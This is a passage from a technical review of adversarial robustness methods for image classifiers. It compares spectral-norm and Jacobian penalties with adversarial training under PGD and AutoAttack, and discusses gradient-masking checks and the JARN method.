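Weight decay alone recovered seven of the 12 percentage points at a single setting, 0.0005, whereas Farnia and colleagues tuned β. If these figures come from the 500 validation images used to choose β, each has a standard error of about two points, so the remaining five-point lead is uncertain too.

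Farnia and colleagues tested their networks with 15 steps of PGD, which can miss adversarial examples that AutoAttack would find, and left DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack for later work. It isn't clear which way this biases the comparison. Very large logits can make the gradient of the cross-entropy vanish, and a cap on the weights helps prevent that. PGD may therefore have overstated the robustness of the uncapped networks more than that of the capped ones.

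### Spectral limits without adversarial training

Farnia and colleagues also attacked AlexNets trained only on unchanged images. Spectral normalisation made these networks more robust, but adversarial training alone helped more, and combining the two helped most.

Pan and Mishra report much larger effects without adversarial training, using a spectral-norm penalty on a VGG16 network that classifies German traffic signs. Under FGSM, accuracy rose from 61.04 per cent without regularisation to 88.25 per cent with the 2017 penalty and 92.92 per cent with their own faster version. Under DeepFool, it rose from 40.06 to 69.30 and 88.94 per cent. The DeepFool figures are suspicious because that attack has no fixed perturbation budget. If it fails on almost nine images in ten, it has probably stopped too early or just short of the decision boundary. Pan and Mishra did not test against PGD or AutoAttack.

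Results under AutoAttack are very different. In *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, Liang and Huang (2020) trained four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, a penalty on other layer norms, or singular value clipping, which lowers any singular value of a convolution above a chosen limit to that limit. Every network had practically zero accuracy at ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, so Liang and Huang reduced the budget to 1/255 to see any differences. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for clipping, the method closest to spectral normalisation.

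| Network | No clipping | Limit 2.0 | Limit 1.0 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2 | 56.7 | 52.2 | 48.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0 | 39.8 | 41.7 | 35.2 |
| SENet-18 | 35.7 | 37.4 | 35.6 | 30.5 |
| RegNetX | 34.8 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 27.7 |

Clipping at moderate limits raised ResNet-18's robustness by a few points, but the strictest limit reduced the robustness of all four networks. Batch normalisation may be part of the reason, because it can restore the scale that clipping removes. *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers* (2024) found that clipping convolutions to smaller values increased the norms of the batch normalisation layers after them. Its clipped networks still did better under 50-step PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

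Liang and Huang found that adversarially trained networks had layer norms about as large as those of ordinary networks, and clearly larger in ResNet and SENet, even though the adversarially trained networks were far more robust. Xiao and colleagues likewise found that the combination of norms in their bound is much larger after adversarial training. Small layer norms are therefore not necessary for robustness. This doesn't refute Farnia and colleagues, who compared adversarially trained networks with and without a cap on the norms. Adversarial training may raise the norms more than robustness requires, and some of the excess may only help fit the training images.

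### Stronger baselines and AutoAttack

The more serious challenge to the reported gains is that stopping adversarial training early might have achieved part of them. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that robust accuracy on test images falls substantially when adversarial training continues for too long. Stopping earlier matched the gains of almost all the improvements to adversarial training that others had proposed. They also tried several regularisers and forms of data augmentation, and none improved significantly on early stopping alone. Farnia and colleagues compared networks at the end of training, when the uncapped AlexNet had already fitted nearly all its training images under attack.

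Small differences in weight decay can have effects of similar size. Pang, Yang and colleagues found in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) that a slightly different value can reduce robust accuracy by more than seven percentage points. In *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 was 48.28 per cent with a weight decay of 0.0003, 54.14 per cent with 0.0005 and 49.69 per cent with 0.0007. The largest difference, 5.86 points, is close to the six-point gain that Farnia and colleagues reported for ResNet under the ℓ2 attack, over a baseline without weight decay.

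Two later projects added spectral penalties to adversarial training of larger networks. In *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory* (2020), Araujo, Negrevergne and colleagues considered power iteration too slow, so they derived an upper bound on the norm of a convolution. A convolution amplifies each regular wave pattern in an image by a factor that depends on how rapidly the pattern repeats. Their algorithm calculates these factors on a grid of frequencies, takes the largest for each output channel and combines these maxima. For a 3-by-3 kernel, ten frequencies in each direction are enough, with a correction for values between the grid points. They report that adding a penalty on this bound to adversarial training made a wide residual network significantly more robust than adversarial training alone did. *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks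 with Toeplitz Matrices* (2021) describes the gain as consistent across ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks of different sizes.

*SpecFormer* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applies a spectral-norm penalty to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use "attention" layers to combine information from them. Each attention layer has three main weight matrices, and the penalty is the sum of their squared spectral norms, estimated with one round of power iteration. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack after adversarial training, in per cent, without and then with the penalty. Imagenette is an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet.

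| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 48.27 → 48.80 | 26.14 → 22.80 | 64.40 → 62.00 |
| DeiT-S | 47.34 → 47.97 | 25.13 → 25.48 | 65.60 → 65.80 |
| ConViT-S | 35.21 → 36.85 | 12.34 → 14.16 | 60.20 → 65.40 |

The average gain is half a percentage point. ConViT-S, the weakest of the three networks when trained without the penalty, gained the most, while ViT-B became less robust on two of the three datasets. On ImageNet, the penalty raised ViT-B's accuracy under 100-step PGD from 32.35 to 32.56 per cent and its accuracy on unchanged images from 60.81 to 62.30 per cent. For some smaller transformers, Hu and colleagues list higher accuracy under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD. AutoAttack contains stronger versions of PGD, so this would be surprising at equal budgets, and those rows are a poor basis for comparison.

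For their networks without adversarial training, the penalty's measured benefit depended heavily on the attack. On CIFAR-10, it raised ViT-B's accuracy from 31.88 to 52.91 per cent under two-step PGD, but only from 9.12 to 10.39 per cent under AutoAttack.

In these experiments, Hu and colleagues penalised the norms of attention matrices instead of capping the norm of every layer, as Farnia and colleagues did. The experiments are still the closest available test of that method with AutoAttack, and they don't reproduce the gains of six to 12 points that Farnia and colleagues reported for AlexNet and ResNet. The benefit seems to depend largely on how much the adversarially trained network overfits without the constraint.

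## Spectral norm of the weights or of the Jacobian: a comparison under PGD

Limits on layer norms gave little robustness without adversarial training, perhaps because they restrain the wrong quantity. A network can have large layer norms and still react weakly to small changes in real images. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) compared a penalty on the layers' spectral norms with one on the Jacobian's spectral norm at the training images. It also showed that PGD searches for a perturbation in much the same way as power iteration searches for the direction that the Jacobian amplifies most.

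### A bound for all inputs and a norm at each image

In a ReLU network, each hidden unit either passes its value on or outputs zero. Let Dᵢ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit in layer i and a 0 for every inactive one. The Jacobian at x is then

J(x) = Wₙ · Dₙ₋₁ · Wₙ₋₁ · … · D₁ · W₁

The weight matrices do not depend on the input. The D matrices do, but their spectral norms never exceed 1, so the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms bounds the spectral norm of J(x) at every input, including inputs that look nothing like an image.

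This bound does not depend on which units are active. Suppose a ReLU layer sits between the two matrices of the earlier example. Where both hidden units are active, the Jacobian is diag(1.5, 1), with a spectral norm of 1.5. Where only the second unit is active, it is diag(0, 1), with a norm of 1. The layerwise bound is 6 in both cases.

Roth and colleagues illustrate the problem with an ideal robust classifier, whose output is almost constant within each class and changes sharply between classes. These sharp transitions make its Lipschitz constant large, even if no images lie there. They therefore expect a penalty on a global bound to act mainly on empty parts of the input space, and a penalty on the Jacobian at the images to act where robustness matters. However, the global bound applies to test images as much as to training images, whereas a Jacobian norm that is small at the training images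 may be larger elsewhere.

### A penalty on the Jacobian's spectral norm

The data-dependent version of spectral regularisation minimises

loss = CE(x) + (μ/2) · σ(J(x))²

averaged over the training images, where σ(J(x)) is the spectral norm of the Jacobian at x and μ is the weight of the penalty. Power iteration finds σ as it does for a weight matrix, with J in place of W. The algorithm never has to write out J, because a forward pass gives J·v and a backward pass gives Jᵀ·u.

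The layerwise penalty needs only one round of power iteration per training step. The Jacobian differs from image to image, and Roth and colleagues ran ten rounds for each image. Their penalty therefore takes as much computation as adversarial training with PGD, which removes the main practical reason to use regularisation instead.

They also give a version without derivatives,

(λ/2) · ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖²

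where v is the direction that power iteration finds. If the network is linear between the two points, this equals the penalty above with μ = λε². Roth and colleagues found it slightly more stable numerically.

### How PGD repeats the steps of power iteration

Consider an attacker who wants to move the logits as far as possible, whatever the correct class. The attack loss is ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂, and the perturbation δ may have a length of at most ε. Each PGD step then works as follows:

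1. Compute the change in the logits, f(x + δ) − f(x). If the network is linear around x, this is J·δ.
2. Divide it by its length to get u.
3. Pass u backwards through the network to get Jᵀ·u, which is the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the input.
4. Add a step of size α in this direction to δ, and shrink the result to length ε if it is longer.

If α is very large, the old perturbation no longer matters, and the new one is ε times the normalised vector Jᵀ·u. PGD has then multiplied by J, normalised, multiplied by Jᵀ and normalised again, which is exactly one round of power iteration. (The attack must start from a random δ, because the loss has no usable gradient at δ = 0.)

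The linear network with J = diag(1.5, 1) shows how this converges. Each round multiplies the first coordinate by 2.25 relative to the second.

| Round | Direction of δ | Change in the logits per unit of length |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.707, 0.707) | 1.275 |
| 1 | (0.914, 0.406) | 1.430 |
| 2 | (0.981, 0.194) | 1.484 |
| 3 | (0.996, 0.087) | 1.497 |

The last column approaches 1.5, the spectral norm of J.

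For other budgets, the spectral norm gives way to a more general operator norm,

‖J‖ₚ,q = max ‖J·v‖_q over all v with ‖v‖ₚ = 1

Here p is the norm that limits the attacker and q is the norm that measures the change in the logits. With p = q = 2, this is the spectral norm. With p = q = ∞, it is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of J. For an ℓ∞ attacker, step 3 keeps only the signs of Jᵀ·u, as in FGSM.

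### The theorem and its conditions

Roth and colleagues prove that adversarial training is equivalent to a penalty on this operator norm if three conditions hold:

- The whole region open to the attacker lies within one linear region of the ReLU network, so that the Jacobian is the same everywhere in it.
- The attack maximises the ℓq distance between the logits of the clean and the perturbed image, with p and q each equal to 1, 2 or ∞.
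- The step size α tends to infinity.

The training objectives then coincide:

CE(x) + λ · max ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖_q = CE(x) + λ · ε · ‖J(x)‖ₚ,q

The theorem equates two search procedures, neither of which is certain to find the true maximum. For an ℓ∞ attacker and q = 2, computing the norm exactly is NP-hard. Tsyganov and colleagues give a simple example of failure for p = 2 and q = ∞, where step 2 keeps only the logit that changed most. With J = diag(2, 1), about 30 per cent of random starting vectors change the second logit more than the first. From those vectors, the procedure stays with the second logit and returns 1, although the norm is 2.

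The condition on the region is demanding, because an image and its FGSM counterpart usually lie in different linear regions, as earlier work on ReLU networks had found. Two of the paper's three referees raised this point in their published reports (NeurIPS, 2020). One doubted that the condition would hold at a realistic budget such as 8/255 but was satisfied after a closer look at the paper's measurements of linearity. The other objected that it would have to hold throughout training. Roth and colleagues argue that the equivalence holds approximately as long as the Jacobian changes little within the budget. They do not prove this, and they call an extension to changing activation patterns highly non-trivial.

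Two referees also pointed out that the theorem does not cover the cross-entropy, the usual attack loss. With the cross-entropy, the vector u in step 2 is p − y, where p contains the predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. With two classes, p − y always points in the direction (−1, 1), so PGD on the example network moves along (−0.832, 0.555) from the first step and never turns towards the dominant singular vector (1, 0). This is the better attack because it changes the prediction at a distance of 0.555, whereas a move along the singular vector has to cover 0.667, even though it moves the logits furthest.

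### Robustness under ten-step PGD

Roth and colleagues trained a network with seven convolutional layers and a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, both with batch normalisation. They used ten-step PGD with the cross-entropy loss as the attack. They set the perturbation budget to the smallest value at which almost every attack on the ordinary network succeeded, which was 1.75 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. If they measured the ℓ2 budget on standardised images, it corresponds to about 0.4 for pixel values between 0 and 1.

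They chose each penalty's weight so that accuracy on unchanged images was about the same as after adversarial training. The table gives these accuracies in per cent.

| Training | Seven-layer network | Wide residual network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5 | 96.3 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 83.6 | 91.8 |
| Penalty on the Jacobian's spectral norm | 84.6 | 91.3 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.9 | – |
| Penalty on the Jacobian's norm for p = ∞, q = 2 | 83.0 | – |
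| Penalty on the layers' spectral norms | 81.5 | – |

Roth and colleagues plotted robust accuracy over a range of budgets but gave no numerical values. The curves for adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty were practically the same on both networks, and far above the curve for ordinary training. The layerwise penalty did not substantially improve robustness, although it lowered clean accuracy by 12 percentage points. Increasing its power iterations from one to ten per training step made no difference. Networks trained with mixtures of adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty performed alike, and the results on SVHN were similar.

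The singular values of the Jacobian follow the same pattern. Adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty both greatly reduced them at 200 test images, while the layerwise penalty had almost no effect. These values are for the last hidden layer and exclude the final weight matrix. Jakubovitz and Giryes had earlier seen some sign that adversarial training shrinks the Jacobian. On MNIST, it lowered the Jacobian's Frobenius norm at perturbed images from 0.188 to 0.143 but left it unchanged at the original images.

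After adversarial training or training with the Jacobian penalty, a network's linear approximation stayed accurate for perturbations up to the training budget, even in the direction of an attack. Both methods enlarged the linear regions around test images but not around random inputs, which supports the claim that they act mainly near the data. In all the trained networks, PGD perturbations pointed largely along the dominant singular vectors, although less so at larger budgets.

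The near-linearity is also some evidence against gradient masking, because gradients are informative in a network that is almost linear. But the attack directions came from PGD, so the measurement could miss directions that PGD fails to find. Roth and colleagues report that more PGD steps did not change their conclusions, but they did not use a gradient-free attack.

The settings listed for the Jacobian penalty also make the agreement between the two methods less surprising. They include an ε, which only the version without derivatives needs, and it equals the attack's budget. The tested penalty therefore seems to have compared the logits at the image with those at a point as far away as the attack could reach. That is much closer to adversarial training than a penalty on derivatives at the image alone.

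### Why the layerwise penalty had so little effect

According to Roth and colleagues, the layerwise penalty failed because it does not depend on the data. Batch normalisation may also explain the failure, because it can restore the scale that a constraint on the weights removes, as Tsuzuku and colleagues argued for Parseval networks. A network cannot lower a Jacobian penalty by shrinking its weights and letting batch normalisation restore the scale, because the Jacobian includes batch normalisation's multipliers. The experiment does not separate the two explanations, because all the networks contained batch normalisation.

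*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives a third reason, for networks that classify the nodes of a graph. Shrinking the weights lowers the penalty on them without improving robustness, as in the two-matrix example. The same is true of the Jacobian penalty, so this cannot explain why the Jacobian penalty worked better.

### Single gradients and the Frobenius norm

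Roth and colleagues also use the link with power iteration to explain why FGSM training and input-gradient penalties protect less against iterated attacks. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the input is Jᵀ·(p − y). Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass, like a single round of power iteration, but the loss sets the logit direction to p − y, which is generally not the one that J amplifies most.

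For example, suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 and one rival 0.09, and the other eight classes share the remaining 0.01. If the logit of one of those eight is very sensitive to the input, it enters the gradient with a weight of only about 0.001, so a penalty on the gradient barely restrains it. An iterated attack can still find this sensitivity, because the probabilities change as the attack changes the image.

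This explanation is incomplete. In a linear network with two classes, one gradient step gives the best attack. Iteration also helps because the gradient changes within the perturbation budget, and the theorem's conditions rule out such changes. It does not follow from the argument that single-gradient penalties must fail, and some later ones came close to matching adversarial training on ImageNet.

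Roth and colleagues make a similar case against the Frobenius norm in their supplement. An ℓ2 attacker can move the logits furthest by perturbing the input along the singular vector with the largest singular value, but the squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squares of all singular values. (The supplement mistakenly calls the norm itself the sum of all singular values.) Suppose a Jacobian has one singular value of 3 and nine of 1. Halving the nine small values reduces its squared Frobenius norm from 18 to 11.25 but does not reduce the largest possible change in the logits. They therefore expect a Frobenius penalty to protect less well against iterated ℓ2 attacks, but they did not test one.

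The spectral norm also gives a better estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. The gradient of the difference between two logits is Jᵀ times a vector of length √2, so its length is at most √2·σ(J). To first order, the distance is therefore at least

margin / (√2 · σ(J))

For the two-matrix example, the spectral norm gives an estimated distance of 0.471, compared with 0.392 from the Frobenius norm and an actual distance of 0.555. With ten classes, the spectral estimate can be at most √10 times the Frobenius estimate. The Frobenius norm, however, takes less computation to estimate.

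In the comparison by Tsyganov and colleagues, the spectral penalty brought little benefit. It changed accuracy from 24.4 to 23.3 per cent under FGSM on CIFAR-100, and from 20.2 to 20.0 per cent under two-step PGD on TinyImageNet. The strength of the penalty may explain the contrast with Roth and colleagues, who accepted a loss of five to nine percentage points in clean accuracy. In Tsyganov and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, the penalty changed clean accuracy only from 75.5 to 75.7 per cent.

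### A cheaper algorithm for the same norm

Johansson, Engsner and colleagues (2022), in *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks*, penalised the same quantity without citing the earlier paper. They add the spectral norm itself to the loss, not its square. For a ReLU network, the algorithm handles each batch as follows:

1. Run the images through the network and record which units are active.
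2. Draw a random input vector v of length 1 for each image.
3. Pass v forward through the same layers with all biases set to zero. Instead of applying ReLU, multiply by the recorded pattern of ones and zeros. The result is J·v.
4. Normalise this vector to get u, and pass u backwards through the transposed layers with the same pattern. The result is Jᵀ·u, and its length estimates the spectral norm.
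5. Average the estimates over the batch, multiply by λ, add the result to the ordinary loss and differentiate with respect to the weights.

Max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch, reuse the positions they selected in the first pass. During training, batch normalisation lets each image affect the outputs for other images through the batch's mean and variance, so Johansson and colleagues hold both fixed while they compute the penalty.

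"Exact" means that the method targets the Jacobian's norm rather than a layerwise bound. The estimate is still approximate, but they found one round of power iteration accurate enough. On a small network, the method took slightly longer than the layerwise penalty but was about a hundred times faster than computing the full Jacobian and its singular values.

They trained a LeNet, a small convolutional network, on Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), and a VGG16 on CIFAR-10. For each method they chose the settings with the lowest validation loss. The table shows clean accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

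| Regularisation | CIFAR-10 | KMNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.59 | 94.36 | 90.35 |
| Weight decay | 89.94 | 95.58 | 90.64 |
| Layers' spectral norms | 89.37 | 95.72 | 90.66 |
| Jacobian, Frobenius norm | 90.21 | 96.39 | 91.00 |
| Jacobian, spectral norm | 90.20 | 96.61 | 91.10 |

Both Jacobian penalties raised accuracy on all three datasets, and the difference between them was small. The layerwise penalty did worse, as one would expect if it restricts the network more than necessary.

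The robustness results are less clear. Johansson and colleagues attacked only the LeNets, with an ℓ∞ budget of 32/255 and steps of 2/255. They used PGD and a variant of it that maximises the change in the predicted probabilities, as well as Square Attack, which needs no gradients. The spectral penalty protected best against PGD and its variant on KMNIST, but every other penalty except weight decay, including the layerwise one, was best for at least one combination of dataset and attack.

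The layerwise penalty did much better here than on the networks of Roth and colleagues. The LeNet had no batch normalisation, which fits the suspicion that batch normalisation had undone the penalty in those networks. The comparison is only suggestive, because the datasets, networks and penalty strengths also differed. Johansson and colleagues chose their settings for performance on clean images, so the experiment does not show how robust each penalty could make a network. They did not include an adversarially trained network or attack the VGG16.

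### Larger decision regions as a sign of robustness

Hoffman and colleagues had argued that Jacobian regularisation makes a network robust by enlarging the regions where its prediction stays the same. Johansson and colleagues tested this on about 8,000 to 9,000 validation images per dataset. They sampled random points on spheres of different sizes around each image and searched for the smallest sphere with a point that the network classified differently from the image.

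On Fashion-MNIST, both Jacobian penalties produced larger regions than the other methods. On KMNIST, all the regularised networks had regions of similar size but differed in robustness, and weight decay gave poor protection despite its large regions. Johansson and colleagues conclude that region size can be a misleading guide to choosing a robust network. They suggest that the shape of the loss also matters, since gradient attacks succeed more easily when the loss is smooth and has large gradients.

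Their measurement supports a narrower conclusion because it captures something closer to robustness against random noise. Random points rarely find the nearest part of a decision boundary. The images have 784 pixels, so a random direction typically has only about 1/28 of its length along any given direction. If the boundary is a flat surface at a distance of 1, a thousand random points per sphere would find it only at a radius of about 9. The true distance to the boundary in the attacker's norm still determines whether an adversarial example exists within the budget, while the shape of the loss affects only whether a particular attack finds it.

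## Testing Jacobian-regularised networks for gradient masking

Penalising the Jacobian shrinks the gradients that gradient-based attacks use, so it might make these attacks fail without moving the decision boundary away from the images. The original studies of Jacobian regularisation did not rule this out, because they relied on DeepFool, FGSM or iterated attacks that sometimes failed even when the perturbation size was unlimited.

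Small gradients alone rarely stop FGSM or PGD, because scaling down the whole gradient doesn't change the steps these attacks take. The exception is a gradient so small that the computer rounds it to zero, as in the overconfident network that Croce and Hein examined. A Jacobian penalty makes such rounding less likely because it keeps the logits small.

A change in the gradient's direction would matter more. The penalty acts at the training images, so it flattens the network less at points further from them. If the remaining gradient at an image points in an unhelpful direction, an attacker who follows it will miss adversarial examples within the perturbation budget.

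### Five signs of masked gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically unusable. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The paper lists five signs that gradients are masked:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterated one. An iterated attack is strictly stronger, so it has probably become stuck.
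- An attack that sees only the network's outputs does better than one with full access. The second attacker has all the information of the first, and more.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images, as the Carlini–Wagner attack did in the tests of Hoffman and colleagues.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack much more successful.

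Athalye and colleagues warn that these signs may not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that showed none of the five signs, yet owed its gain in accuracy to masking. The defence adds random noise to a network's weights during both training and use. On 100 ImageNet classes, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 50.94 per cent accuracy under ten-step PGD, and adding the noise raised this to 60.60 per cent. When the attacker averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.50 per cent, below that of the network without noise.

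AutoAttack is a useful further test because it removes two common causes of failure. Its versions of PGD start with a step of twice the budget. They halve the step when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best loss has stopped improving, and then continue from the best point so far. One version also replaces the cross-entropy with a ratio of logits, which in its basic form is

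−(z_c − highest other logit) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z_c is the logit of the correct class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all logits by 100 does not change it.

### Jacobian penalties without adversarial training

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) applied most of these checks to networks trained on CIFAR-10, including three trained with a penalty on the Jacobian's Frobenius norm. PGD took 25 steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget. The gradient-free attack, SPSA, took 15 steps with 256 samples per step. It estimates a direction by comparing the network's outputs on randomly altered copies of the image.

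The table gives accuracy in per cent, at a budget of 8/255 unless stated otherwise. The weight multiplies the Jacobian penalty in the loss.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | PGD, 16/255 | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ResNet-18 | 97.5 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Jacobian penalty, weight 0.1 | 77.5 | 12.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 18 | 4.0 |
| Jacobian penalty, weight 0.5 | 71.0 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 19 | 6.0 |
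| Jacobian penalty, weight 1 | 63.5 | 18.5 | 13.0 | 1.0 | 22 | 10.0 |
| Adversarial, PGD | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 8.0 | 39 | 27.5 |
| Adversarial, FGSM, failed run | 78.0 | 73.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient clipping | 93.0 | 54.0 | 11.5 | 4.0 | 41 | 0.0 |

Nearly all the figures are multiples of 0.5, which suggests a sample of 200 test images. The SPSA figures are whole numbers, so that sample was probably 100. If the AutoAttack sample was 200, the 10 per cent accuracy represents 20 images, and the true value could plausibly be between about 7 and 15 per cent. The PGD-trained network would then have classified 55 images correctly, or 27.5 per cent, which is well outside that range. The small sample and the unpolished state of the draft are both reasons not to rely on differences of a few percentage points.

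Testing with FGSM alone would have ranked these networks in the wrong order. The undefended ResNet-18 kept 43 per cent accuracy under FGSM, more than the PGD-trained network and more than twice as much as any network with a Jacobian penalty, but PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. The original evaluation of Parseval networks used only FGSM, so it could have the same error.

The three Jacobian-regularised networks pass the checks for gradient masking. PGD lowered their accuracy further than FGSM or SPSA did. Doubling the perturbation budget reduced accuracy to at most 1 per cent, and PGD with no limit on the perturbation reduced it to zero. AutoAttack found adversarial examples for only one, six and six more images than PGD, in order of increasing regularisation weight. Judging by AutoAttack, most of the small gain measured with PGD is therefore real.

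The SPSA results are the weakest part of this evidence. On another undefended ResNet-18, which Gomes had trained for only 20 epochs, SPSA left 12 per cent accuracy, while PGD reduced accuracy to zero. Because SPSA missed so many adversarial examples on an undefended network, it would not reliably expose gradient masking in other networks.

A network trained with gradient clipping, which limits the size of each weight update, failed one of the checks. SPSA reduced its accuracy to 41 per cent, while FGSM reduced it only to 54 per cent despite having access to the gradients. FGSM was the stronger attack on the Jacobian-regularised networks. Gomes classes the clipped network as having masked gradients, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero, from 11.5 per cent under PGD.

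### More informative gradients, but little robustness

Gomes also measured the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations, which shows how well the gradient at an image predicts where an iterated attack will end up. The cosine is 1 if the perturbations point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. At 8/255 it was 0.06 for the undefended ResNet-18. With Jacobian weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 it rose to 0.58, 0.64 and 0.67, close to the 0.72 of the PGD-trained network. For the failed FGSM run it was 0.07.

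Masking would produce the opposite result. The penalty made the gradient more useful to the attacker, which also explains why FGSM did much better against these networks than against the undefended one. Gomes cautions that the measure varies between architectures and is based on intuition and experiment rather than theory, but here it agrees with the attack results.

The gain was still small, and it came with a large loss of clean accuracy. At a regularisation weight of 1, the network lost 34 percentage points of clean accuracy relative to the undefended ResNet-18 and gained 10 points under AutoAttack. PGD training produced almost three times as much robustness, with slightly higher clean accuracy.

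Even that comparison makes the penalty look better than it should, because the PGD-trained network was a poor example of adversarial training. Gomes also tested a published ResNet-18 trained with a fast form of adversarial training, which had 42.5 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack and 83.5 per cent on clean images. Croce and Hein measured almost the same values on the full test set, 43.21 and 83.34 per cent.

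The Jacobian penalty gave little robustness even on the training images, so overfitting does not explain its weak result on new ones. On the training images, the network with a penalty weight of 1 had 70.5 per cent clean accuracy and 12.5 per cent under AutoAttack. The PGD-trained network had 91.5 and 61.0 per cent, although adversarial training loses much of this robustness on new images.

A more likely reason is that the penalty controls the slope only close to each image. Gomes compared a logit at a perturbed image with its linear approximation from the original image. At 8/255, the relative error was 0.49 for the strongest Jacobian penalty and 0.43 for PGD training. At 16/255, the errors rose to 2.44 and 0.57. The flat region around each image seems to be smaller when training doesn't include perturbed images.

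Results for CURE, a 2019 method that penalises the curvature of the loss near the training images, support this explanation. CURE discourages the gradient from changing over a short distance, instead of only making it small at one point. In Gomes's tests, a CURE network and the network with the lightest Jacobian penalty both had a clean accuracy of 77.5 per cent, but under AutoAttack the CURE network kept 33.5 per cent and the Jacobian network 4 per cent. The two networks came from different training set-ups, so the choice of penalty may not account for the whole difference.

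Le, Tariq and Woo (2023), in *Bridging Optimal Transport and Jacobian Regularization by Optimal Trajectory*, obtained a better result for the penalty alone. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with the random estimate of Hoffman and colleagues and a penalty weight of 0.02. Its accuracy was 84.99 per cent on clean images, 22.67 per cent under 20-step PGD and 20.54 per cent under AutoAttack. Again, the stronger attack removed little of the measured gain. But PGD training of the same architecture gave more than twice the accuracy under AutoAttack, 45.77 per cent, and slightly higher accuracy on clean images, 86.54 per cent.

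Le and colleagues also measured the average size of the loss gradient per pixel. On clean images it was 0.0105 with the Jacobian penalty and 0.0158 after PGD training. On images altered by 20 steps of PGD it was 0.0370 and 0.0586, respectively. The Jacobian-regularised network had smaller gradients in both cases, although it was less robust. As the two-matrix example showed, a small gradient is of little use if the margin is also small.

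### JARN: gradients that resemble images

*Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (Chan, Tay and colleagues, 2019) used gradients differently and produced a much more misleading result. Earlier researchers had noticed that the gradient of the loss, displayed as a picture, loosely resembles the input image in adversarially trained networks but looks like noise in ordinary ones. The paper tested whether training a network to have image-like gradients would make it robust. Despite its name, the method, JARN, acts on the gradient of the loss, a single vector, and not on the whole Jacobian.

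JARN borrows the discriminator from generative adversarial networks. For each batch, training proceeds as follows:

1. Add uniform random noise of up to ε to every pixel.
2. Compute the cross-entropy and its gradient with respect to the image.
3. Pass the gradient through a small "adaptor" layer, which brings its values into the range of an image.
4. Give the discriminator both the real images and the adapted gradients, and measure how well it tells them apart.
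5. Update the classifier to lower its cross-entropy and to make the gradients harder to distinguish from images. Update the adaptor for the second purpose only.
6. At intervals, update the discriminator to distinguish them better.

Chan and colleagues used this procedure only in the last quarter of training. An epoch took 217 seconds, compared with 704 seconds for adversarial training with seven-step PGD.

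Their theoretical argument starts from an inequality that others had proved. Let g be the gradient of the difference between the two highest logits. Then

estimated distance to the boundary ≤ |⟨x, g⟩| / ‖g‖ + C / ‖g‖

where C is a positive constant and the first term measures how closely the gradient aligns with the image. Better alignment raises this upper limit, but a higher upper limit does not force the distance itself to grow.

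In the two-matrix example, x = (1, 0.5) and g = (1.5, −1), so the alignment term is 1/1.803 = 0.555, which is exactly the distance to the boundary. Adding a bias that lowers the margin from 1 to 0.1 leaves the gradient and its alignment with x unchanged, but reduces the distance to 0.055. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between alignment and robustness is strict only for linear models, and that their inequality is not a strict bound on what JARN achieves.

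They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 | 13.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random noise only | 94.0 | 67.4 | 44.6 | 19.7 | 7.48 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 95.7 | 28.3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| JARN | 93.9 | 67.2 | 50.0 | 27.6 | 15.5 |
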